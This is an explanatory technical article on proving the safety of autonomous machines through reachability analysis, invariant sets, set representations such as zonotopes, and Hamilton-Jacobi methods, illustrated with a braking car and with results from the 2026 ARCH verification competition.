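# Proving the safety of autonomous systems: reachability analysis, invariant sets and their relation to testing

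## What it means to prove that an autonomous system is safe

Formal safety verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that an autonomous machine, such as a driverless car, an aircraft on autopilot or a warehouse robot, cannot get into a dangerous condition. The proof concerns a model of the machine, which consists of equations for how it moves, a description of its controller, and limits on what its surroundings can do to it. Within those limits, the proof covers every possible behaviour, including those nobody has tried. In testing, engineers run the machine or a simulation of it many times and look for failures. Industry relies mostly on testing, according to *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, 2021). The two approaches are increasingly treated together. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues,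 places the search for failures in the same framework as reachability analysis, the family of methods that compute where a system can go.

### States, inputs and disturbances

The *state* of a system is the list of numbers that fixes how it can evolve next. For a car on a straight road, position and speed will do; an aircraft needs altitude, heading, bank angle and several more. Two kinds of influence change the state. The *control input* is whatever the controller chooses, such as throttle, brake or steering angle. The *disturbance* is any influence the controller does not choose: wind, sensor error, the driver in the next lane. With x for the state, u for the control input and d for the disturbance, the model takes the form

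dx/dt = f(x, u, d)

The left side is the rate at which the state changes. The function f describes the physics that determines this rate from the current state and inputs.

The modeller must also set bounds on u and d, such as the strength of the brakes and the maximum wind speed. *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (2014), a tutorial, treats disturbances as a set of admissible values, without probabilities. A proof must therefore cover gusts within the bounds that always blow at the worst moment, just as it covers calm air, but it does not cover gusts outside the bounds.

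A controller is a rule that sets u based on the available information about the state. The controller and the physical system act on each other, and together they form the *closed loop*. Once the rule is fixed, the starting state and the history of disturbances determine the *trajectory*, the path of the state through time.

Digital controllers also switch between modes. A thermostat turns a heater on and off, and the room's temperature follows one equation while the heater is on and another while it is off. A system that evolves continuously within each mode and can jump between modes is called a *hybrid system*.

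### A car that has to stop

A safety problem specifies a set of initial states, a set of unsafe states and a time horizon, which may be infinite. The system is safe if no allowed trajectory leads from an initial state to an unsafe one within the horizon. Chen and Sankaranarayanan define the problem this way in *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*. Mitchell gives essentially the same definition in *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis* and adds that the analysis applies only to the mathematical model that represents the system.

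Suppose a car is driving straight at a stationary obstacle. Its state consists of the gap s to the obstacle, in metres, and the speed v, in metres per second. The gap shrinks at the rate v, and the speed changes at the rate u, the acceleration the controller chooses. The car never reverses, and it can brake at no more than b = 8 m/s². The unsafe states are those with s < 0, so a car that stops with its bumper just touching the obstacle counts as safe. *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (Platzer, 2012) analyses nearly the same car, with a stoplight in place of the obstacle.

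Under full braking the car takes v/b seconds to stop. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it travels v²/(2b) metres. It stops in 2.5 seconds and 25 m from 20 m/s (72 km/h), and in 6.25 m from 10 m/s.

A disturbance, such as an obstacle that may approach at any speed up to V, increases the distance needed to stop safely. For this case, *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) adds the term V·v/b, the distance the obstacle can cover while the robot brakes. With V = 2 m/s, the car at 20 m/s needs 30 m instead of 25 m. Before proving safety, one must also decide what counts as unsafe. The paper's safety requirement applies only while the robot is moving, so an obstacle that runs into a stopped robot does not violate it.

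The simple car, with the obstacle at rest, is enough to introduce the sets on which verification depends.

The *forward reachable set* contains every state the system can be in at a given time, starting from a given set of states. Suppose the car starts with a gap between 40 and 42 m and a speed between 19 and 20 m/s, and brakes fully. One second later, its speed is between 11 and 12 m/s and its gap is between 24 and 27 m. Not all combinations of these values are possible, because faster cars have travelled farther. A car still moving at 12 m/s, for example, has a gap of at most 26 m. Plotted with gap on one axis and speed on the other, the reachable set is a slanted parallelogram. The forward reachable tube is the union of these sets over all times up to the horizon.

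The *backward reachable tube* contains all states from which the worst disturbance can force the system into the unsafe set within the horizon, whatever the controller does. At 20 m/s, a car less than 16 m from the obstacle will hit it within one second even under full braking. Between 16 and 25 m, the car will still hit it, but later. With a horizon long enough for the car to stop, the tube consists of all states with s < v²/(2b), together with the unsafe states themselves. Platzer gives the example of a car that brakes too late behind another. By the time it brakes, no choice of acceleration can prevent the crash, so the error was the earlier decision to keep accelerating. In general, computing the tube means solving a game between controller and disturbance. Mitchell proved that the tube correctly determines whether some control input can keep the system safe, whereas the corresponding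 forward sets can give the wrong answer.

An *invariant set* is a set of states that the system never leaves once inside. For the fully braking car, the states with v² ≤ 2bs form an invariant set. While the car moves, v² and 2bs both fall at the rate 2bv, so the inequality continues to hold. Once the car stops, neither changes. Since v² is never negative, no state in the set has a negative gap. This proves, without computing any trajectories, that a car starting in the set stays safe for unlimited time.

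A controller that only brakes is easy to prove safe and no use as a driver. Platzer lets the controller switch between accelerating at A and braking at b, which makes the car a hybrid system, and lets up to ε seconds pass between decisions. The controller may accelerate only if the car could still stop after another ε seconds of acceleration:

2bs ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv)

With A = 2 m/s² and half a second between decisions, a car at 20 m/s may accelerate only if it has at least 37.8 m ahead. It could cover 10.25 m of that in the half second, reaching 21 m/s, and would then need the remaining 27.6 m to stop. Under this rule, v² ≤ 2bs is again invariant.

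The starting state has to lie inside the invariant set. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) includes this condition in its theorem, since no controller can guarantee safety from a state that already violates the requirement. It also leaves the system parameters as symbols, so one proof covers infinitely many designs. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) proved in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* that a car on a single lane avoids collisions with moving cars ahead or behind on trips of any length, even as its reaction time and braking power vary within bounds.

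### Why many good runs do not settle the question

A simulation computes the trajectory from one initial state under one disturbance history and checks whether it enters the unsafe set. If it does, the model is unsafe and the engineers have a concrete run to study; otherwise, they know only that this run is safe. Even the small patch of starting states above, 2 m wide and 1 m/s high, contains infinitely many others, and Platzer concludes more generally that no finite set of tests alone can demonstrate safety.

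A fine enough grid of tests can establish safety only if it comes with a proof about all the runs in between. For the braking car that proof takes only a little arithmetic, because neighbouring runs resemble each other: an extra metre of gap at the start is an extra metre at the end. Switching makes the proof much harder, since two trajectories that start almost together can end up in different modes. Chen and Sankaranarayanan give an example with three state variables, four modes and a small disturbance, in which only 6 of 5,000 trajectories from random starting points reached one of the modes. Only those six could have revealed a fault confined to that mode. Chen and Sankaranarayanan have also encountered more realistic systems in which nearly 100 million random simulations missed a violation that a more exhaustive method found quite easily. Sampling can still support statistical claims,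 which are different from proofs.

Reachability analysis computes sets of states instead of individual runs. At each time step, it computes all the states that any admissible input can produce from any state of the previous step. *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* compares this to exploring a tree breadth-first, level by level, whereas simulation follows one branch to its end before starting the next.

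### Why the exact sets are usually out of reach

School algebra gives the exact sets for the braking car. For most models nobody has such formulas, and for many classes of model no general procedure can exist. Computer scientists call a problem *undecidable* if no algorithm answers it correctly, in finite time, for every instance. Reachability is undecidable even for some simple systems. In *On the Analysis of Dynamical Systems having Piecewise-Constant Derivatives*, Asarin, Maler and Pnueli studied systems that move at a constant velocity within each of finitely many flat-sided regions of space. They found an algorithm that decides reachability in two dimensions and proved that none exists for three or more.

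In *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998) drew the line between decidable and undecidable systems more precisely. Reachability is decidable for a finite-state machine with clocks that all run at the same rate. Adding a single stopwatch, a clock that the machine can pause, makes it undecidable. Their proof uses such a system to simulate a two-counter machine, a primitive computer whose memory consists of two whole numbers but which can in principle carry out any computation. The construction stores a counter value n as the clock reading 2^(1−n), so 0 becomes 2, 1 becomes 1 and 2 becomes ½. Adding one to the counter means halving the reading, subtracting one means doubling it, and the stopwatch makes both operations possible. The system then reaches a certain mode exactly when the computer halts, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a computer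 halts. The readings stay within a short interval, which can encode arbitrarily large counter values because it is infinitely divisible.

No physical clock has infinite precision, so the construction is a poor model of any real machine. It limits what verification software can guarantee for a whole class of models, but does not settle what a person or program can prove about one particular car. Chen and Sankaranarayanan point out that nonlinear equations are enough to make the problem undecidable, even without switching between modes. A time limit helps in some cases. *On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time* (2011) shows that it makes the problem decidable for one class of automata, provided their variables never decrease. Without that condition, the problem is undecidable even with a time limit.

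For the automata that Henzinger and colleagues studied, a step-by-step search from the initial states will eventually find the unsafe set if it is reachable. If it is not reachable, the search may run forever without establishing that the system is safe.

### Proof by over-approximation, and its three verdicts

Verification avoids this problem by computing an *over-approximation*, a set that is guaranteed to contain the true reachable set but may be larger. If the over-approximation does not touch the unsafe set, neither does the true set, so the proof is complete even though the true set is unknown. The upright rectangle around the slanted parallelogram above is an over-approximation. It contains every state the car can reach, along with some it cannot, such as having 27 m left at 12 m/s. Methods differ a good deal in the shapes they use for over-approximations.

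The smaller the safety margin, the more precise a proof must be. Suppose the car is 30 m from the obstacle, travelling at 20 m/s, and brakes fully, which stops it after 25 m. A program without the formula for stopping distance can bound the distance by dividing time into steps and assuming that the car travels through each step at the speed it had when the step began. Because the car is slowing down, this can only overestimate the distance. With one-second steps, the bound is 20 + 12 + 4 = 36 m, which exceeds the available 30 m, so the program cannot rule out a collision. With quarter-second steps, the bound is 27.5 m, which proves that the car is safe.

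A verification attempt can therefore end in one of three verdicts. The verdict is *verified* if the over-approximation does not overlap the unsafe set, and *falsified* if someone finds an actual trajectory into the unsafe set. It is *unknown* if the two sets overlap but no such trajectory has been found, as after the one-second steps. An overlap alone does not show that the system is unsafe, because it may contain only states the system cannot reach. Althoff and colleagues also mention under-approximations, which lie wholly inside the true reachable set. If an under-approximation overlaps the unsafe set, the system can reach an unsafe state.

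Chen and Sankaranarayanan illustrate two of the verdicts with an automated insulin pump. They computed the blood glucose levels that a patient could reach over 24 hours under two versions of the control algorithm. They proved that glucose stays below 260 mg/dl under one version but could not prove it for the other. The second version's safety remains unknown because glucose may actually exceed 260 mg/dl, or the computed set may include levels that the patient cannot reach.

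A method is *sound* if it never declares an unsafe model safe. The program with one-second steps is sound, but it would not be if it used the speed at the end of each second instead of the start. It would then calculate a stopping distance of 12 + 4 + 0 = 16 m and declare that a car starting 20 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s is safe. That car hits the obstacle after 1.4 seconds at about 9 m/s. This small numerical change would mean that no "verified" result from the program could be trusted. Platzer remarks that sound reasoning about such systems is surprisingly difficult to achieve. His approach is to check a small number of elementary proof rules once and derive everything else from them.

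A result is *conservative* if it rejects or restricts behaviour that is safe. Conservatism comes in degrees, and more computing time can often reduce it. At 20 m/s, the program requires 36 m with one-second steps, 27.5 m with quarter-second steps and 26 m with tenth-of-a-second steps. Soundness does not come in degrees. A program that answers "unknown" to every question is sound, but it could not be used in a car on the road.

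## Propagating sets of states forward in time

Forward reachability analysis over-approximates the set of reachable states one short time interval at a time, starting from the initial states and ending at the time horizon. The method is most mature for linear systems, where its steps are also easiest to follow.

### Four steps for a linear system

A system is linear if its state changes at a rate of the form

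dx/dt = Ax + d

The fixed matrix A describes the closed loop. The input d represents influences that do not depend on the system's state, such as wind, and may vary over time within a bounded set. The braking car fits this form because the gap s changes at the rate −v and the speed v changes at the constant rate −8.

Bjørn, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation*, describe the standard procedure, which divides time into steps of length δ. The program begins by computing the *matrix exponential*

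e^(Aδ) = I + Aδ + (Aδ)²/2 + (Aδ)³/6 + …

where I is the identity matrix. Without any input, multiplying a state by this matrix gives the state δ seconds later. For the car and a step of one second, the multiplication subtracts v from s and leaves v alone. Applied to all the starting states at once, it turns the rectangle of gaps from 40 to 42 m and speeds from 19 to 20 m/s into a slanted parallelogram with gaps from 20 to 23 m. This is where the car would be if it coasted.

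Next the program adds the effect of the input. In a linear system, the effects of the starting state and the input add up, a property called *superposition*. Compared with coasting, braking at 8 m/s² for one second leaves the car 4 m farther from the obstacle and 8 m/s slower, which gives the gaps of 24 to 27 m found earlier. If the deceleration can vary between 7 and 8 m/s², the input has a set of possible effects, which increase the gap by 3.5 to 4 m and reduce the speed by 7 to 8 m/s. The program then adds every element of this set to every state the car could reach by coasting, an operation called the *Minkowski sum* and written ⊕. The resulting gap is between 23.5 and 27 m, and the speed is between 11 and 13 m/s.

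These sets cover only the start and end of the second. To cover the whole interval, the program takes the convex hull of the two sets, which is the smallest set that contains both and every straight line between its points. Trajectories curve, so they can leave the hull. For example, a car that starts 40 m away at 20 m/s and brakes at a constant 8 m/s² is 31 m away after half a second, but the midpoint of the straight line between its first and last states is at 32 m, so the true state lies outside the hull. The program must enlarge the hull by a bound on how far trajectories can curve away from the straight line. This bound shrinks with the square of the time step, and for this car it is 1 m with one-second steps and 0.25 m with half-second steps.

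The result is a set Ω₀ that covers the first interval. Every later interval follows by repetition,

Ωₖ₊₁ = e^(Aδ) Ωₖ ⊕ V

where V contains everything the input can contribute in one step. The program tests each Ωₖ for overlap with the unsafe set. The same matrix serves at every step and everywhere in the state space, so the program needs to compute it only once. According to Althoff and colleagues, the distance between the computed tube and the true one shrinks at least in proportion to δ, provided that the program never simplifies the sets along the way. Whether it can avoid doing so depends on how it stores them.

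### Boxes, zonotopes and other ways to store a set

The simplest choice is a *box*, which stores a lower and an upper limit for each state variable. A *zonotope* stores a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, …, gₚ called generators. It contains every point

c + α₁g₁ + … + αₚgₚ, with each α between −1 and 1

The car's starting rectangle is a zonotope with centre (41, 19.5) and generators (1, 0) and (0, 0.5). To multiply a zonotope by a matrix, one multiplies its centre and each generator by the matrix. After one second of braking at 8 m/s², the centre is (25.5, 11.5) and the generators are (1, 0) and (−0.5, 0.5), which describe the slanted parallelogram exactly. To add two zonotopes, one adds their centres and joins their lists of generators.

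A *support function* describes a convex set by how far it extends in each direction. For a direction ℓ, its value is the largest ℓ·x over all points x in the set. To add two sets, a program adds their support function values in direction ℓ. To multiply a set by a matrix M, it evaluates the original support function in the direction Mᵀℓ. If the unsafe states are those where the gap s is negative, the program needs only the smallest possible value of s at each step and never has to construct the set.

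Boxes and zonotopes have flat sides, and all three representations describe only convex sets. A *polynomial zonotope* also allows powers and products of the coefficients. For example, the points (α, α²), with α between −1 and 1, form an arc of a parabola, which no ordinary zonotope can represent. The comparison by Althoff and colleagues shows that no representation makes every operation efficient. In the table below, "inexact" means that the result generally has a different kind of shape, so the program must enclose it in a larger set of the original kind. The table also includes polytopes, sets described by a list of linear inequalities.

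| Representation | Multiply by a matrix | Add two sets | Apply a quadratic function | Intersect two sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | inexact | cheap | inexact | cheap |
| Polytope | cheap if the matrix is invertible | cost can grow exponentially with dimension | inexact | cheap |
| Zonotope | cheap | cheap | inexact | inexact |
| Support function | cheap | cheap | inexact | exact, but no simple formula |
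| Polynomial zonotope | cheap | cheap | exact, but expensive | inexact |

Zonotopes and support functions suit the linear algorithm well because it consists almost entirely of the operations in the second and third columns.

### The wrapping effect

Boxes work poorly for the most frequent operation, multiplication by a matrix. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026) works through a classic example by the mathematician Ramon Moore, the system dx/dt = y, dy/dt = −x. This system rotates all states around the origin at the same rate, so a square of starting states turns without changing size. Suppose the square is 0.1 wide and the program advances by an eighth of a turn per step. After the first step, the true square stands on its corner, and the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide. The program then turns this larger box by 45° and encloses it in another upright box. After eight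 steps, the true square is back where it started, but the computed box is 1.6 wide, 16 times the width of the square.

The *wrapping effect* occurs when each enclosure contains some states that the system cannot reach, and the next step treats them as reachable. Smaller steps make it worse when a square set of states rotates and the program encloses it in an axis-aligned box at each step. One full turn in steps of 1° inflates the box's width about 480-fold, because the program boxes the set 360 times instead of the eight times required with 45° steps. A zonotope avoids the problem because its generators rotate with the square and return to their original values after a full turn.

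The boxes can keep growing even when the system is stable. Suppose each step turns the square by 45° and shrinks it by 20 per cent. The true set shrinks towards a point, but the box grows by 13 per cent per step, since 0.8 × √2 is about 1.13. *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (2022) explains why. The true sets evolve under the system's matrix, but the widths of the boxes evolve under the same matrix with its minus signs removed, so any cancellation between entries is lost.

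The drawback of zonotopes is that every step adds the generators of V to the list, so the thousandth set has about a thousand times as many generators as V. Programs limit the list by *order reduction*, which replaces a zonotope with a slightly larger one that has fewer generators, usually by enclosing some of the generators in a box. *RAZeR* (2026) notes that repeating this at every step brings back the wrapping effect, and therefore evaluates a reduction method over the whole analysis rather than a single reduction. Althoff and colleagues note that once a program reduces its sets at every step, a smaller δ no longer guarantees a better result.

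For linear systems, a rearrangement of the arithmetic removes most of the difficulty. Writing M for e^(Aδ), two steps of the recurrence give

Ω₂ = M²Ω₀ ⊕ MV ⊕ V

The program can track the sets MᵏΩ₀ and MᵏV separately. Multiplying either set by M leaves its number of generators unchanged. The program keeps the sum V ⊕ MV ⊕ … as a running total, which it never multiplies by M. Even if it encloses that total in a box, no later step transforms the box, so the errors add up instead of multiplying. Time and memory then grow only in proportion to the number of steps.

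Choosing δ remains awkward because a fixed step must be small enough for the moment when the system comes closest to the unsafe set. Bjørn and colleagues' program instead adapts the step to the safety requirement. It starts with a large step, halves it whenever the enclosure touches the unsafe set, and doubles it after four successful steps in a row without halving. Doubling δ only requires squaring the matrix exponential, so the program computes the full series once. On a model with 578 state variables, it proved safety in 2.6 seconds and 971 steps. Two established algorithms with fixed steps took 123 and 688 seconds, and the faster of them needed 50,000 steps. The program's sets are only as accurate as needed to check one requirement, so checking another requires a new run.

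### Nonlinear systems

Superposition fails for nonlinear systems, so the effect of a disturbance depends on the system's current state, and no single matrix moves all states forward. One remedy, *conservative linearisation*, replaces the equations with linear ones near the current set, bounds the error, and treats it as an extra disturbance. The linear algorithm then applies until the set is about to leave the region where the bound holds, and the program then linearises again.

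A car moving at 20 m/s with its heading at an angle of ψ radians to the road drifts sideways at 20 sin ψ metres per second. A linear model replaces this with 20ψ, and the difference between sin ψ and ψ is at most |ψ|³/6. If the heading is known to within 0.1 radians, about 6°, the error is at most about 0.003 m/s. If it is known only to within 0.5 radians, the bound rises to 0.42 m/s, 125 times as much. A larger set therefore brings a larger error, which enlarges the set for the next step. In a stable system the dynamics may shrink the set faster than the errors enlarge it, but otherwise the computed set can become extremely large within a few steps.

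The most direct countermeasure is *splitting* the initial set. The program analyses each piece separately, and the union of the results covers every state reachable from the initial set. Halving the range of headings cuts the error bound above to an eighth, and the pieces can be analysed in parallel. But halving the range of every variable once produces 2ⁿ pieces in n dimensions, which is 16 for four variables and 32,768 for fifteen.

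Another approach is to approximate the solutions instead of the equations. A *Taylor model* consists of a polynomial and a remainder interval, and it guarantees that the true function lies within the interval around the polynomial. For reachability the polynomial gives the state as a function of time and of the initial state. Take the equation dx/dt = −x², with x starting somewhere between 0.9 and 1.1 and a step of 0.1 time units. Writing a for the starting value, the second-order polynomial is

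x(t) ≈ a − a²t + a³t²

To find a valid remainder, the program guesses an interval and checks it. Any true solution satisfies x(t) = a − ∫x² dt, with the integral running from 0 to t. The program substitutes the polynomial plus the guessed interval into the right-hand side. If the result lies within the polynomial plus that same interval, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that the true solution does too. Here a guess of ±0.001 fails because the calculation returns errors as low as −0.0017. A guess of ±0.002 succeeds because the errors lie between −0.0019 and 0.0006. When a guess fails, the program enlarges it or shortens the time step.

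A Taylor model keeps the relation between each state variable and the starting state. In interval arithmetic, x − x for x between 0 and 1 gives any value from −1 to 1, because the calculation treats the two occurrences of x as unrelated. In a Taylor model, the polynomial terms cancel. This curbs the wrapping effect, though the remainder is still a box and can grow. Taylor models also take more computation, since a general polynomial of degree 3 has up to 120 terms in 7 variables and about 177,000 in 100. *Offline and Online Use of Interval and Set-Based Approaches for Control* (2023) adds that narrowing a predicted set with new sensor readings during operation requires intersecting two sets, which takes a lot of computation with Taylor models.

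Reachable states are much easier to bound for some nonlinear systems. In a *monotone* system, raising any part of the initial state never lowers any part of a later state. Chen and Sankaranarayanan explain in their survey that two simulations, from the lowest and highest corners of a starting box, then bound every state the system can reach from that box. Traffic networks are often monotone.

### When a set meets a mode switch

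A hybrid system can jump between modes when its state satisfies a condition called a *guard*. The trajectories in a set usually meet the guard at different times, so the set overlaps it for a while. Suppose the car coasts until the gap is 30 m and then brakes. From the starting rectangle, the gap reaches 30 m after 0.50 to 0.63 seconds, depending on the initial state. With steps of 0.01 seconds, about 14 consecutive sets overlap the guard. The program must intersect each of them with the guard and use the result as an initial set for the braking mode.

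If every switch multiplies the number of sets by 14, three switches produce 2,744 sets. Programs avoid this growth by merging the sets into one enclosure at each switch, which Althoff and colleagues call clustering, but the merged set again contains unreachable states and so reintroduces wrapping. The intersection also causes an error that a smaller time step does not remove, because a zonotope cut by a plane is generally no longer a zonotope.

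The difficulty depends less on the number of jumps than on how uncertain they are. The annual ARCH competition, in which developers run their verification tools on shared problems, includes an electromechanical brake whose controller switches 1,001 times at nearly fixed moments. For the version with exact switching times, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, 2026), which covers the problems with linear dynamics, lists 0.10 seconds for the tool JuliaReach and 23 seconds for the tool CORA. A spacecraft that may abort its approach to a target switches only a few times but is much harder to verify. CORA needs 11 seconds if the abort comes at exactly 120 minutes, but 239 seconds if it can come at any time in the first 240 minutes, a case for which JuliaReach has no result.

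Guards that a set only grazes are also awkward, because some trajectories cross them and neighbouring ones do not. The competition's nonlinear category includes a predator-prey model in which some trajectories cross a circle twice and others four times. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2026) records that all four set-propagation tools handled this model, but it has only two variables.

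Set propagation normally proves safety only up to a time horizon, but the proof can extend to unlimited time if the reachable set returns inside an earlier one. For a platoon of three vehicles that lose and regain radio contact, CORA enlarged the reachable set at 50 seconds by 1 per cent and checked that the system re-entered the enlarged set. The analysis therefore already covers all later behaviour.

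### The 2026 competition

CORA, developed at the Technical University of Munich, runs in MATLAB. JuliaReach is an open-source package written in Julia. They were the only entrants in the linear category of the 2026 competition. The organisers run all tools on the same machine and do not rank them.

The largest linear problem models heat spreading through a block, with one state variable for the temperature at each point of a mesh. CORA solved the version with 125,000 variables in 1,193 seconds. JuliaReach took 3,180 seconds and enclosed the states only at discrete points in time, not between them. Neither tool solved the version with one million variables, for which a full matrix would take up eight terabytes.

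At this scale, both tools use *Krylov methods* instead of computing the full matrix exponential e^(At). These methods approximate the product of e^(At) and a vector q by a combination of q, Aq, A²q and so on. For the 125,000-variable block, JuliaReach used a 131-dimensional space of such combinations. *Reachability Analysis of Large Linear Systems with Uncertain Inputs* (Althoff, 2017) extended these methods to inputs that vary arbitrarily over time.

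The heat problem is easier than its size suggests. It has no inputs, and its safety requirement concerns the temperature at a single point. The only uncertainty is the initial temperature of one heated region, so the initial set is a line segment in 125,000 dimensions, a zonotope with one generator. Chen and Sankaranarayanan's survey credits earlier work with analysing linear systems of more than a billion variables. That work also relied on favourable structure, since the equations were sparse and only a few variables mattered to the initial and unsafe sets.

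The category's set of random systems is a better guide to everyday use. The organisers generate these systems on the evaluation server so that nobody can tune a tool to them, and place the unsafe sets close to the reachable ones to make the problems hard. CORA solved the largest system, with 5,000 state variables and five varying inputs, in 26.7 seconds. JuliaReach, which simply halved its time step after each inconclusive attempt, solved none with 500 variables or more. Size was a poor predictor of computing time, as CORA took 37 seconds for a system with 100 variables. All the random systems were strongly stable, so old errors die out quickly, but they last longer in a lightly damped beam with 2,000 variables. JuliaReach took 4 seconds on the beam when the load was uncertain but constant, and 869 seconds when it could vary over time.

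The nonlinear problems are thousands of times smaller. Six tools took part, though KeYmaera X and PRoTECT construct proofs about invariants instead of propagating sets. The table gives the other four tools' computation times in seconds, from the report by Geretti and colleagues. A dash means the tool produced no result.

| Problem | State variables | Ariadne | CORA | DynIbex | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
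| Predator and prey, with a circular guard | 2 | 81 | 9.6 | 21 | 1.6 |
| Spacecraft rendezvous | 4 | – | 37 | 141 | 61 |
| Coupled oscillators | 5 | – | 571 | 1,028 | 0.4 |
| Enzyme reactions, largest initial set | 7 | 299 | 248 | 1,820 | 0.9 |
| Car following a planned path | 10 | – | 152 | 573 | 32 |
| Power grid after a fault | 15, plus 27 algebraic equations | – | 299 | – | – |

The times are not always comparable. JuliaReach cannot handle disturbances that vary over time, so its result for the car covers only unknown but constant disturbances and is weaker than CORA's. For the oscillators, the report's table gives a time of 571 seconds for CORA, but its text lists CORA among the tools that did not finish in reasonable time. Another *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026) covers controllers that contain neural networks.

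In the enzyme problem, the computation needed rose sharply with the size of the initial set. When the uncertainty in each of the seven concentrations grew from ±0.01 to ±0.1, CORA's time rose from 9 to 248 seconds and DynIbex's from 12 to 1,820 seconds. CORA had to replace linearisation with a polynomial method, and DynIbex split the initial set 64 times. DynIbex's final range for one concentration was still 2.07 wide, compared with 0.03 for JuliaReach. For the oscillators, CORA split the initial set into 13 pieces, while Ariadne did not finish because it would have needed too many pieces.

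### Why linear systems scale so much further

For a linear system, the program can bound one variable without computing a set that describes the whole state. To bound the temperature at the centre of the block, it propagates one direction through the matrix and evaluates a support function. The other 124,999 temperatures matter only through their effect on that one. In a nonlinear system, the linearisation error at each step depends on the ranges of all the variables in the nonlinear terms, so the program must keep tight bounds on those variables even if the safety requirement concerns only one of them.

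In a linear system, the error from one step also doesn't affect the size of the error that the next step introduces, and the rearranged recurrence keeps the two separate. In a nonlinear system, a larger error in one step leads to a larger error in the next. Splitting and higher-order polynomials can counter this, but the computation they require rises steeply with the number of variables. Developers limit that computation where they can. In every nonlinear problem that JuliaReach solved in 2026, it used polynomials that were only first order in the initial state, and used higher orders only for time.

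Results on nonlinear problems also depend on the settings the user chooses. Chen and Sankaranarayanan report that different settings of their tool Flow* lead to vastly different computing times and errors. The competition's developers chose many of their settings by hand, even changing tolerances partway through a run. *Toward Automated Verification of Dynamical Systems Using Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis* (Wetzlinger, 2024) presents algorithms that adjust all such settings automatically, and CORA used them for several of the problems above. On nonlinear benchmarks, these algorithms were about as fast as tools that experts had tuned.

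## Solving backward for the states that are already lost

Forward propagation needs a finished controller, because the reachable sets depend on how the system responds. To find the states from which no controller can keep the system safe, one works backward from the unsafe set and looks for the best response at every state. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* does this by treating safety as a game between the controller and the disturbance.

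### The game and its value

The game uses a *margin* g(x), a function that is positive outside the unsafe set and zero or negative inside it. For the braking car, g is the gap s. For two aircraft, it can be the distance between them minus the distance that counts as a collision. The score of a trajectory is the smallest margin along it, since a single moment of contact is a crash. The controller maximises this score and the disturbance minimises it.

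The *value function* V(τ, x) is the score under optimal play on both sides, starting from state x with τ seconds remaining. If V is positive, the controller can keep the system out of the unsafe set for those τ seconds. If V is zero or negative, the disturbance can force the system in. The backward reachable tube is therefore the set of states with V ≤ 0. This convention treats a margin of exactly zero as lost, so in the earlier example, a car that stops with its bumper just touching the obstacle now counts as unsafe.

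The rules favour the disturbance by letting it respond instantly to the control input. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) points out that this informational advantage makes the result conservative. The advantage disappears if the control and the disturbance contribute separately to the motion, roughly as an engine and a headwind do, because neither side then gains by knowing the other's current move.

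For the braking car, the controller's best play is to brake fully, and the value function has a formula:

V = s − vτ + bτ²/2 while the car is still moving, and V = s − v²/(2b) once τ is long enough for it to stop

If the horizon is long enough for the car to stop, the states with V ≤ 0 are the same lost states as before, those with s ≤ v²/(2b). At 20 m/s, this limit is 25 m. The value also measures how safe the other states are. A car 30 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s has V = 5, so it can stop with 5 m to spare.

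Suppose that a disturbance, such as a wet road, may cut braking by up to 10 per cent. In the worst case, the full cut lasts for the whole stop and leaves 7.2 m/s². The car then needs 20²/14.4 = 27.8 m to stop, so every state between 25 and 27.8 m is added to the tube.

### The equation behind the value function

Nobody can guess the best play for two manoeuvring aircraft so easily. The value function follows instead from an equation, the *Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality*:

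max{ ∂V/∂τ − H, V − g } = 0, with V = g at τ = 0

H = max over u, min over d, of ∇V · f(x, u, d)

∇V contains the slopes of V in each state variable, so ∇V · f is the rate at which V changes as the state moves. The Hamiltonian H is the best rate the controller can achieve at this instant against the worst disturbance.

The expression ∂V/∂τ − H is the *differential branch*. Lengthening the horizon by an instant adds one more move to the start of the game, and the value changes by the effect of that move. For the car at 20 m/s with one second remaining and no disturbance, the slope of V is 1 in the gap and −1 in the speed. The gap shrinks at 20 m/s and full braking reduces the speed at 8 m/s², so H = −20 + 8 = −12. Differentiating the formula for V with respect to τ also gives −20 + 8 = −12, so the branch is zero.

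The expression V − g is the *obstacle branch*. The value V cannot exceed the current margin g, because the present moment is part of the trajectory. V equals g when the worst moment is now, as when two aircraft are already flying apart. Without this branch, the equation would give the margin at the end of the horizon, and two aircraft that collided and then separated would count as safe.

The outer maximum requires that neither branch is ever positive and that at least one is zero at every point. V can have kinks, for example where turning left and turning right are equally good escapes, and its slopes do not exist there. Mathematicians therefore use a generalised solution, the *viscosity solution*, which is unique and equals the value function. The input that achieves the maximum in H is the best escape manoeuvre, which engineers can also use during operation.

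### Solving the equation on a grid

The standard solver stores V on a grid covering the state space. It starts from V = g and advances τ in small steps. At each step it estimates the slopes of V from neighbouring grid points, calculates H, and adds H times the step length to V. It then keeps the smaller of the old and new values, which enforces the obstacle branch.

With steps of 0.1 seconds, the first step lowers the braking car's value at 20 m/s by 2 m, the next by 1.92 m, and so on. After 25 steps the reductions reach zero, and the solver keeps the old value from then on. This gives V = s − 26, which matches the 26 m from forward propagation with the same step length. Practical solvers are more accurate. The one in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) estimates each slope from six neighbouring cells and builds each time step from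 three stages.

The difficulty is the size of the grid. With 100 points per dimension, three state variables require 10⁶ values, or 8 megabytes at eight bytes each, while six require 10¹² values, or 8 terabytes. Halving the spacing in six dimensions multiplies the number of points by 64 and forces the solver to take shorter time steps.

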